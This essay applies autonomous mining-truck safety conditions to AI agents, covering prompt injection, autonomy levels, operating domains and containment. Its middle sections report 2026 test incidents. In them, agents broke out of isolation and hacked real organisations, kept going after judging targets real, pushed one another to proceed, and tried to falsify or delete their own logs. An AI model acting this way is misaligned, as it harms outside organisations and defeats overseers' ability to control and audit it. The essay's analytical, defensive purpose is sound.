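A stranger can stop an autonomous haul truck by standing in front of it, but can't give it a new destination that way. An AI agent reads web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and its model receives both these and its instructions as text. If a page contains an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

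*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes three conditions that together make planted instructions dangerous: the agent has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can act on outside services. A stranger who isn't authorised to see the data can then plant a sentence that gets the agent, which is authorised, to fetch the data and send it out. Many useful agents meet all three conditions. An assistant that answers email, for example, has to read private messages, open mail from strangers, and send replies.

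Strangers can also reach an agent through add-ons. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people control through messaging apps, and its users share add-ons in a public marketplace. Li and colleagues report that a security firm's first audit found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or about 12%, and that the known total later reached 1,184. These figures don't show how many people installed the malicious add-ons. But a mine that admits only specially fitted vehicles controls entry more strictly than this marketplace did.

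### Closed-world design in an open world

Dietterich uses the term closed-world design for designing around a defined task and a list of known hazards, with a safety margin around each hazard. This approach suits a haul truck, but every part of it is harder for an agent. The task is whatever the user types, and the hazards include anything that could go wrong in any system the agent can reach. Margins are especially hard to set. Engineers can measure a margin in metres on a haul road, but no comparable distance separates a test system from a real one, and the two may even have the same name.

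Dietterich explains the underlying difficulty with four spaces, each containing the one before: the task, whatever the system can represent, whatever its designers know about, and everything that could happen, which has no known limit. In a narrow system, the first two are the same. His team trained software to identify 54 kinds of freshwater invertebrate from photographs, and it was right about 90% of the time. But there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect, and samples from a stream also contain leaves and rubbish. When the team tuned the software to flag unfamiliar specimens, it missed about 20% of them and wrongly flagged about 20% of the familiar ones. Dietterich concludes that the software was unusable in the field until someone solved that problem.

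Most agents use large language models, which improve on this considerably. Dietterich says these models can represent nearly everything their designers know about. An agent can probably recognise a one-wheeled electric board, a Portuguese tax form or an unusual error message without special training. He adds that what the models have learned may be unreliable, so an agent may recognise a situation and still be wrong about it.

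*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by sudden, unannounced changes that designers did not anticipate or that training data did not cover. An open-world AI system has to detect the change and adapt by itself in the middle of the job. The paper contrasts this with driverless cars, whose developers collect data from the whole fleet, retrain the software and send out a new version. Waymo can take its cars off the freeways while it updates them.

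Holder and colleagues list eight types of change and illustrate them with chess. The table applies five of them to a mine and to an agent.

| What changes | In a mine | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Unfamiliar debris on the road | A file in an unfamiliar format |
| Other actors | A visitor's vehicle without a transmitter | Another company's agent |
| Interactions | Switching off one vehicle releases another | Two agents overwrite each other's work |
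| Environment | A sudden storm | A website changes its rules overnight |
| Other actors' goals | Rare, since nearly everyone works for the site | A page written to steal data |

A mine's operators can prevent many of the changes in the middle column, or at least announce them, but nobody can do that for the whole internet.

SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023, provided some encouraging evidence. Its evaluators changed games and other tasks without telling the systems' designers in advance what the changes would be. According to Holder and colleagues, some systems coped well without accurately detecting the change, because their method didn't depend on whatever had changed. An agent may therefore not need to recognise every surprise to keep working.

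But a system can keep working after a change without staying within its limits. The programme measured adaptation by dividing the adaptive system's performance after the change by an ordinary system's performance before it. If the ordinary system won 80% of its games before the change and the adaptive one won 60% afterwards, the score was 0.75. An agent that recovered by breaking a rule nobody had thought to score would get the same score as one that recovered equally well within the rules.

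### Boundaries that people set wrongly

In 2026, agents from four AI companies got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Most of the cases happened because people had left open a boundary they believed was closed, much as the Western Australian mine gave its drill the wrong boundary. These cases took place in hacking exercises run by the security firm Irregular, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company.

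*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside service and that OpenAI's models hacked the website of an unidentified institution.

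These four incidents share a cause, so they are not independent warnings. Irregular says the Google and Meta incidents involved the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's models were taking the same test. Another person told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

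The models' instructions were wrong too. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the information. The fact that they got in is therefore weaker evidence about the models than how they behaved once there were signs that the targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 concluded in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real and decided it wasn't, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. This illustrates the unreliable knowledge that Dietterich warns about. The third and newest model, which Anthropic was using only for research, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic says the pattern fits the idea that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three isolated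 incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Google says Gemini also stopped by itself in all three of its cases. The company does not regard the incidents as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. In Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), a Google security executive says the model "acted appropriately", while Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, objects that models are carrying out real attacks. Stopping is better than carrying on, but Gemini stopped only after it had gained access.

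Google disclosed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It said the incidents had caused no harm and did not warrant disclosure. Near misses in mines also often go unreported because nobody was hurt.

### Boundaries that agents got past

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* distinguishes this case from the ones at Meta and Anthropic because OpenAI's agents found their own way out. The controls had flaws, as most do, but people had put them in place and believed they worked.

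No haul truck has done anything like this, because a truck's software picks a path from a fixed set, the mapped roads within its permitted section. It never evaluates a path across the boundary. An agent that can write and run code picks from a much larger set of actions, which can include changing the boundary itself. It can choose a forbidden action without any desire to escape. If no permitted action will finish the task and a forbidden one might, a planner that scores actions only by progress on the task will rank the forbidden one higher.

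OpenAI's findings fit this explanation. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (about 22%) were ones that none of its models had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during an earlier training run, which had rewarded some of those attempts. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer sometimes tried riskier strategies, but none of this behavior improved the agents' scores.

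A boundary that is good enough for trucks may be too weak for agents. Suppose a fence has a gap along 1% of its length. It will stop 99% of trucks that drift into it at random. An agent that tries each hundredth of the fence in turn will find the gap within 100 tries.

It is less clear whether the agents recognized in their reasoning that they were doing something wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. Evidence OpenAI published in August makes it hard to believe that this was true of all the agents, since one described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and potentially out of scope. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

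Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents that the company Trajectory Labs was testing probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff, but did not access private data. Trajectory Labs then moved the test to a copy of the site and added controls, but some agents got past them and reached the real site. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI had not verified this. The testers had set an impossible task and told the agents never to give up. The case shows that agents can behave this way under such pressure, but not how often they do.

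People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that nearly all these agents were being tested, often with instructions to break into something. OpenAI and Anthropic had also removed some of the safeguards found in their public products. That is a strong reason not to apply the rate of these incidents to ordinary office work, where the mix of situations is very different.

A few cases come from outside hacking tests, but the evidence for them is thinner. ITPro reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, but doesn't say whether the agent bypassed a working control. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, relaying Reuters, reports that Meta's Muse agent read an employee's private messages without permission. Meta described such behaviour as "isolated incidents". ITPro also says OpenAI and Anthropic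 could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but without a definition of a breach or a count of runs, that number is weak evidence of how dangerous agents are.

### Many copies and no distance

A company can start another copy of an AI agent in moments, while a mining company has to buy, fit out and commission every truck it adds. Rare behaviour in agents therefore soon becomes a regular event. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 more runs would produce about four more cases. This is only a rough guide, because four of the six runs were of the same exercise and the faulty test environment is no longer in use.

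Copies can also combine their efforts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another, although the company meant to keep them apart. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Driverless trucks also share information, but they do so through the mine's traffic control software.

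The agents also took goals from one another, so the text that redirects an agent doesn't have to come from an outsider. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover attacking a real company, and it paused. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

In the Epoch AI case, about 40 agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours, according to TecnoAndroid, or more than three every second. That is too fast for people to supervise the way a controller watches 25 trucks. Distance also does little to slow the harm. A sliding truck takes several seconds to cross into the next lane, so a driver who sees it may have time to get out of the way, but an agent's command can reach a computer on another continent in a fraction of a second.

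### Differences that favour agents

A loaded haul truck can crush a car even after its software has ordered it to stop, because its mass keeps it moving. An AI agent has no mass and stops acting as soon as someone cuts off its tools. None of the companies reported physical injuries in these incidents. This advantage is smaller when an agent can change something that people's safety depends on, such as a patient's medication record.

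Developers can also test an agent thousands of times on a copy of a system, whereas a mine would not repeatedly send a truck down an icy ramp to measure how often it slid. But a truck behaves the same way on a test road as on a haul road with the same surface, while an agent's behaviour may depend on whether it believes its surroundings are real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it went ahead after concluding that it was in a simulation. An agent could similarly behave well in a test and then behave differently on the real system.

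Software can record everything an agent does, often including its written reasoning, whereas investigators of a mine accident seldom have a record of what the driver was thinking. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

A record is useful only if somebody reads it, though. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify or delete their own records, and METR says they built working prototypes for part of this.

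At least in systems that keep backups, people can reverse many of an agent's mistakes by restoring a deleted file or an earlier version of a program, whereas nobody can undo a collision. Disclosure is harder to reverse, because restoring a database doesn't delete copies of its contents. An operator also can't always recall what an agent has released. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and by then it had run on 15 real systems.

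## Which site conditions can be reproduced for AI agents

Companies that use AI agents already reproduce some of a mine's conditions. They give the agent a fixed job, keep it away from systems it could damage, and have people check its work. This is fairly easy inside a company's own systems and much harder when the agent deals with strangers.

### How companies use agents now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so each percentage is based on fewer than 86 answers. For example, 60 people answered the question about the number of steps.

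About 68% of these agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Short plans leave less room for mistakes to build up. If each step is 99% reliable, a 10-step plan has about a 90% chance of having no errors, compared with about 37% for a 100-step plan.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. It does each task by itself but cannot pick a different goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do not reach real systems.

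The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and left out agents that never reached users. The survey therefore shows that restrictions are common among the agents companies kept, but not that restrictions made those agents succeed. It is also a year old. Reid and colleagues consulted only a selection of Australian and other companies in mid-2026, but found much the same pattern. Agents with more freedom mostly did internal work that someone could check, while agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs and strict limits.

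Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, sampled from its customers' traffic. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in this sample.

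Anthropic's own model classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably below 73%. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test and undo most work. The results may be quite different for agents that handle money or medical records.

### A narrow domain for software

An agent's operating domain consists of the tasks it may do, the tools it may use and the data it may see. A company can describe these limits in the agent's instructions or enforce them with separate software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to act as a research analyst, which may still be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker. The instructions make such an order less likely, but only a separate authorisation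 system can block it.

Formal definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) for agents are new. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), nobody had extended the idea beyond attributes that matter to cars, such as roads and weather. Most audits test an AI system's general properties without accounting for where people will use it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes ODDs for agents in that industry. It lists 52 uses, from lending to insurance, and defines each domain by factors including its data, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. An agent that receives a request outside its domain should halt, refuse or pass the request to a person. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money to cover possible losses.

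The most detailed proposal comes from Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define the ODD as the set of world states in which someone has certified the agent to act. It has five dimensions:

- physical conditions, such as obstacles
- what the agent's sensors can perceive
- context, such as the time of day and who is present
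- governance, meaning who has authorised what
- social rules, such as privacy.

Inside the operational design domain (ODD), the agent has an autonomy envelope, which sets how independently it may act, which tools it may use, and how long it may run before a check. If conditions get worse, the software shrinks the envelope or hands control to a person. In one example, a care home robot has to visit three rooms. The software blocks the visit to one room because it is closed for a clinical procedure, and the robot has to drive slowly through a dim corridor.

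Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single filter can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with the rules before it knows anything about the building. It can check whether a room is open only after observing the building, and whether the robot is moving safely only while it moves. If the three checks hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

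p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If the probability for each check is 99%, this gives at least 97% overall. An agent doing 2,000 tasks a month could fail up to 60 of them, on average, without breaking that guarantee. The researchers also say that nobody has worked out how to estimate these probabilities from an agent's records, where one event often depends on the one before.

An office agent's operational design domain (ODD) can exclude emails from dishonest senders, but the agent has no sensor to detect dishonesty, whereas a robot can measure the light in a corridor. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) warns that even ordinary ODDs only approximate real conditions, and that systems need monitors to detect when they are outside their ODD.

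A company also has to decide how much an agent may do by itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user keeps. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds five levels of agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect. The table puts the two scales side by side, but an agent can be high on one and low on the other.

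| Level | Autonomy: the user's role | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs every task | Work only with the text it receives |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Use safe local tools, such as a form checker |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback and direction | Read outside sources without changing them |
| 4 | Approver, who signs off important actions | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
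| 5 | Observer, who watches and can step in | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

Safin and Balta think a company can safely move an agent up one scale if it keeps the agent low on the other. An agent that only reads new laws and writes summaries can run unattended, but one that changes official records should wait for a person to trigger each step. They consider agents at the top of both scales the hardest to deploy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly predicts that most real uses will stay at the lowest three of its five levels of permitted autonomy.

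These levels are design choices, so a company can adopt them without waiting for better models. But somebody has to keep the permissions up to date as the work changes. If they are too tight, staff will keep having to do the agent's job, and if they are too loose, the agent will be able to act outside its intended domain.

### Keeping agents away from live systems and strangers' text

For an agent, segregation lowers the chance that a mistake reaches something real.

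A company can let an agent work on a copy of a system and check the changes before applying them to the original. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did this. Another team's agent could read its company's live systems but not change them, so it investigated faults and wrote bug reports for engineers. These methods slow the work somewhat, because someone or something has to review the changes.

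A copy protects the original only if nothing connects the two, and in several of the 2026 incidents people wrongly believed that a test environment was closed. Reid and colleagues recommend containment testing, in which people take the place of the AI model and try to break out. A company also cannot copy everything its agent will meet, since it can copy its own accounts software but not its bank's fraud checks or its suppliers' habits.

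Companies can also withhold live credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to real accounts. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025), Lù, Kamath and colleagues suggest password managers that use a credit card number without showing it to the agent. This keeps the number secret, but an agent that can trigger the password manager can still buy the wrong thing, so a spending limit is also necessary.

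One team in Pan and colleagues' study gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. That stops employees from using the agent to open files they couldn't open themselves. But an employee's permissions cover their whole job, so this can give an agent access it doesn't need, such as access to the payroll for an agent that only books meeting rooms.

Text from strangers is harder to keep out, because reading it is often the agent's job. Instructions planted in such text are most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can act on outside services, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one of these. For instance, once an agent has read a stranger's email, the software that runs it could stop it from sending messages until a person has approved the draft.

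Reid and colleagues suggest treating anything an outside tool returns as untrusted, and removing or isolating text that looks like an instruction. This is weaker than withdrawing the agent's tools, because instructions and information often look alike, and a sentence such as "Please use our new bank account from now on" is both. Withdrawing tools works even if nobody recognises the attack, but it stops an email assistant from replying by itself. The restriction also has to cover the agent's notes, or the untrusted text could return in a later session, after the restriction has ended.

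Companies seem to have given little attention to this by 2025. The people Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality before security and relied mostly on general restrictions such as read-only access. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, one of the three dangerous conditions.

### Owner control on a shared internet

A company has as much control over agents in its own systems as a mine has over its trucks, and in some ways more. It can change every agent's permissions in a moment and keep a record of every action. On the open internet, it controls only its own side of each exchange. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company working there can restrict its agent so tightly that strangers can do little with it, or adopt voluntary standards with others that help agents recognise and trust one another.

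One such standard would change websites to suit agents. Lù and colleagues point out that agents currently use pages designed for people. A screenshot leaves out the contents of closed menus, and a page's full code can run to more than a million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. They estimated that one 20-step task could cost about $40 at 2025 prices.

One proposal is a separate agentic web interface, a kind of envelopment for websites. It would offer the same basic actions on every site, so agents wouldn't have to relearn how to sort a list or fill a basket. It would also hide sensitive information, ask the user before deleting an account, and make agents queue when too many arrived at once. A site could use it to let agents do more than its existing APIs allow, but less than a human visitor can.

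Lù and colleagues offered no prototype because they think researchers, developers and users should design the interface together. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) has since presented VOIX, a framework for agent-facing pages. Website owners would have to build and maintain such pages but would benefit from lower server load.

These interfaces would make websites more predictable, but a fraudulent shop could still follow the standard perfectly. The interfaces also give the website's owner most of the control and the agent's owner very little.

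Another standard would identify agents, much as transmitters identify vehicles in a mine. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, it lets the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an independent body would describe how autonomously an agent behaves, so that other developers and agents would know what to expect.

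A mine operator can turn away a vehicle without a transmitter. On the open internet, as Reid and colleagues note, no central party can shut down a dangerous agent everywhere or require agents to have identities. Reputation scores may not solve this, because agents could collude to raise one another's scores. A company can refuse unidentified agents on its own website, but it will lose some honest customers.

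Models may also be poor at spotting deception on their own. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find a liar among them. Agents playing the liar won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced when skilled humans play. The result may not carry over to business, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's judgement of strangers.

Identifying an agent is useful mainly because it connects the agent to somebody who can pay for the harm it does. Dismissal and fines don't deter an agent, so Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each agent.

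### Supervision, stopping and reporting

A company can have a person step in at fixed points, which Safin and Balta call checkpoints, or only when the agent asks, which they call escalation. A checkpoint always stops the agent at the same step, however confident the agent is. Escalation saves people's time, but it depends on the agent noticing that it can't handle a situation, and an agent that a stranger has deceived has no reason to ask for help.

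People also supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic examined the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which asks users to approve each action unless they switch this off. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

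Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but experienced users might also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. It would be understandable if users came to trust the agent somewhat more, since people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions.

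People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In the sample of tool calls, people were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for complex ones. The typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, and a supervisor who checks at the end of such a turn may have hundreds of actions to review.

Stopping one's own agent is easier. The surest way is to withdraw its credentials, because this works whatever the agent is trying to do. Reid and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which are hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how much it spends and how often it uses a tool. They admit that these limits are difficult to choose.

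After an agent stops, someone may have to undo its work. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) treats rollback (returning a system to an earlier stable state) as the counterpart of a vehicle's low-risk stop. Rollback works for a company's own database but cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

Restarting an agent is also risky, as it is for haul trucks. Suppose a connection fails after a bank accepts a payment but before the agent receives the confirmation. If the agent restarts and tries again, it may pay twice. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) warns against assuming an action succeeded because the command went through. The agent should check with the bank before it resumes, and each payment should have a unique reference so that the bank can reject a duplicate.

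Public reporting on agents would be technically simple, since software can log everything an agent does, but no single company has all the information. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into whole tasks or tell real actions from tests. The company that runs the agent and the organisation it affects have the rest, and both may prefer not to disclose it. Western Australia can publish summaries of mine incidents because mine operators must report them to a regulator. Similar reporting for agents would require a regulator that could demand records from several companies, often in different countries.

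### An agent that pays invoices

In this invented example, a company receives 2,000 invoices a month. About 1,800 come from suppliers it knows, and 200 come by email from suppliers it has never used.

The company first gives its agent mine-like conditions and only the 1,800 familiar invoices. *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a suitable document, an "Agent Operating Envelope", which lists the accounts, data, tools and outside parties an agent may deal with, along with its limits and the conditions for withdrawing its authority. For this agent, the rules might be:

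- It may handle an invoice only if the supplier is on an approved list, the company placed the order, and the warehouse has confirmed delivery.
- It puts each payment in a queue, and ordinary software checks the payment and sends it.
- That software pays only into the bank account on file, which the agent cannot change, and never more than the order allows.
- A person approves any payment over $5,000 and handles any invoice that fails a check.
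- The software pays out no more than $100,000 a day, and staff can halt the queue at any time.

The agent still does useful work, because invoices arrive in many layouts and it has to work out that "12 bx A4 wht" on an invoice means the twelve boxes of paper on an order. If someone hides an instruction in an invoice, the agent may try to pay a stranger, but the payment software will block the payment. A misled agent could still delay correct invoices or approve a bill for faulty goods. The company could usually recover that money, because it would have gone to a known supplier.

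The company then lets the agent handle the other 200 invoices by email, and several of the conditions disappear.

The domain is no longer narrow, because the agent may deal with any number of outside parties, who may email to dispute a price, ask for a deposit or announce a change of bank. Park distinguishes systems that respond predictably, such as the company's own accounts software, from people, who can refuse. An agent can command the software, but it can only make a proposal to a supplier and wait for an answer, and the supplier may lie.

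Segregation also gets weaker, because the agent now reads strangers' text and can also see private orders and send replies. The company could have one agent with no other access read the email and fill in a fixed form, and have a second agent work only from that form. A strict form keeps out most planted instructions but not false information, since a fraudster can supply a valid account number.

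The company loses most of the control an owner has. It can't train a new supplier's staff or inspect the supplier's systems. Because it has never dealt with the supplier before, it also has no trusted phone number to call to confirm the bank details.

Some site conditions can be reproduced for an AI agent that pays suppliers. Staff can approve payments, but if checking a new supplier takes 15 minutes, checking 200 a month takes 50 hours. Staff can also stop further payments to a fraudster, but they cannot always recover money already sent, because the fraudster may have emptied the account. The company has a full record of its own side of each exchange, but it cannot see whether the same email has fooled other companies.

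If one in 100 of the new invoices were fraudulent and the agent caught 90% of the frauds, the company would pay a fraudster about once every five months. But if a fraudster finds wording that the agent accepts, the 90% catch rate no longer applies, and the same email may work on every company that uses the same model. Under the earlier rules, no wording could have got a stranger paid, because the payment software didn't depend on the agent's judgement.

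The company can restore much of the missing control by having a person check each new supplier once and add it to the approved list, after which the agent can handle that supplier's invoices. Mines do something similar when they make a visitor's vehicle follow an escort. Checking suppliers first keeps unknown ones away from the agent, but it takes up the 50 hours that the agent was supposed to save.

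### What restriction costs

Critics can object that people want general agents for jobs that nobody has specified in advance, and that this approach removes that advantage. If a company can write down every permitted step, it might as well write an ordinary program. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits make an agent less able to solve problems, and Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them.

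Anthropic has some evidence for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that one of its models could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, but warns that this is not directly comparable with how long agents run in practice. A 50% success rate might be acceptable for a first draft of a program but not for paying invoices. Anthropic sells these agents, so it gains if people give them more freedom.

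Restricting an agent's actions does not restrict what it can understand. The invoice agent needs a general model to read untidy invoices, even though it can only put payments in a queue. Restricted agents also seem to be useful. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 83% of the developers who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the job preferred the agent. But these are developers' opinions of their own products, and the survey missed anyone who had given up because the limits were too tight.

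Companies can also place restrictions where they disrupt work least. Anthropic objects to requiring human approval for every action because this causes delay without necessarily making anyone safer. But if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, requiring approval for just those would rarely interrupt work. The share of irreversible actions would be higher for an agent that mainly sends emails or payments.

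The loss from this restriction therefore depends on how much of the job involves unfamiliar people and unexpected situations. If the invoice agent saves five minutes on each familiar invoice and 15 on each new one, keeping it away from new suppliers gives up 50 of the 200 hours it could save each month. For an agent meant to find new suppliers and bargain with them, the same restriction would give up nearly all the benefit. Competitors may accept the risk instead, and so may private users, who don't need anyone's approval. The critics are right about this kind of work, but a mine's safety record also offers the least reassurance about it.

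### Rating each condition

The ratings below are judgements about what a careful company could do with current methods.

| Condition | In a company's own systems | On the open internet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow domain | Reproducible | Partly reproducible | Permissions limit what the agent does, not what it meets |
| Segregation from live systems | Reproducible | Partly reproducible | A company cannot copy other people's systems |
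| Separation from untrusted text | Partly reproducible | Partly reproducible | False information can pass through a strict form |
| Owner control | Reproducible | Not reproducible | Nobody can set rules for everyone |
| Identified, accountable agents | Reproducible | Partly reproducible | Schemes are voluntary and incomplete |
| Supervision | Partly reproducible | Partly reproducible | Agents can act faster than people can review |
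| Reliable stop | Reproducible | Partly reproducible | A stop cannot recall money or data already sent |
| Public incident reporting | Partly reproducible | Partly reproducible | Records exist, but several parties hold them and may not share them |
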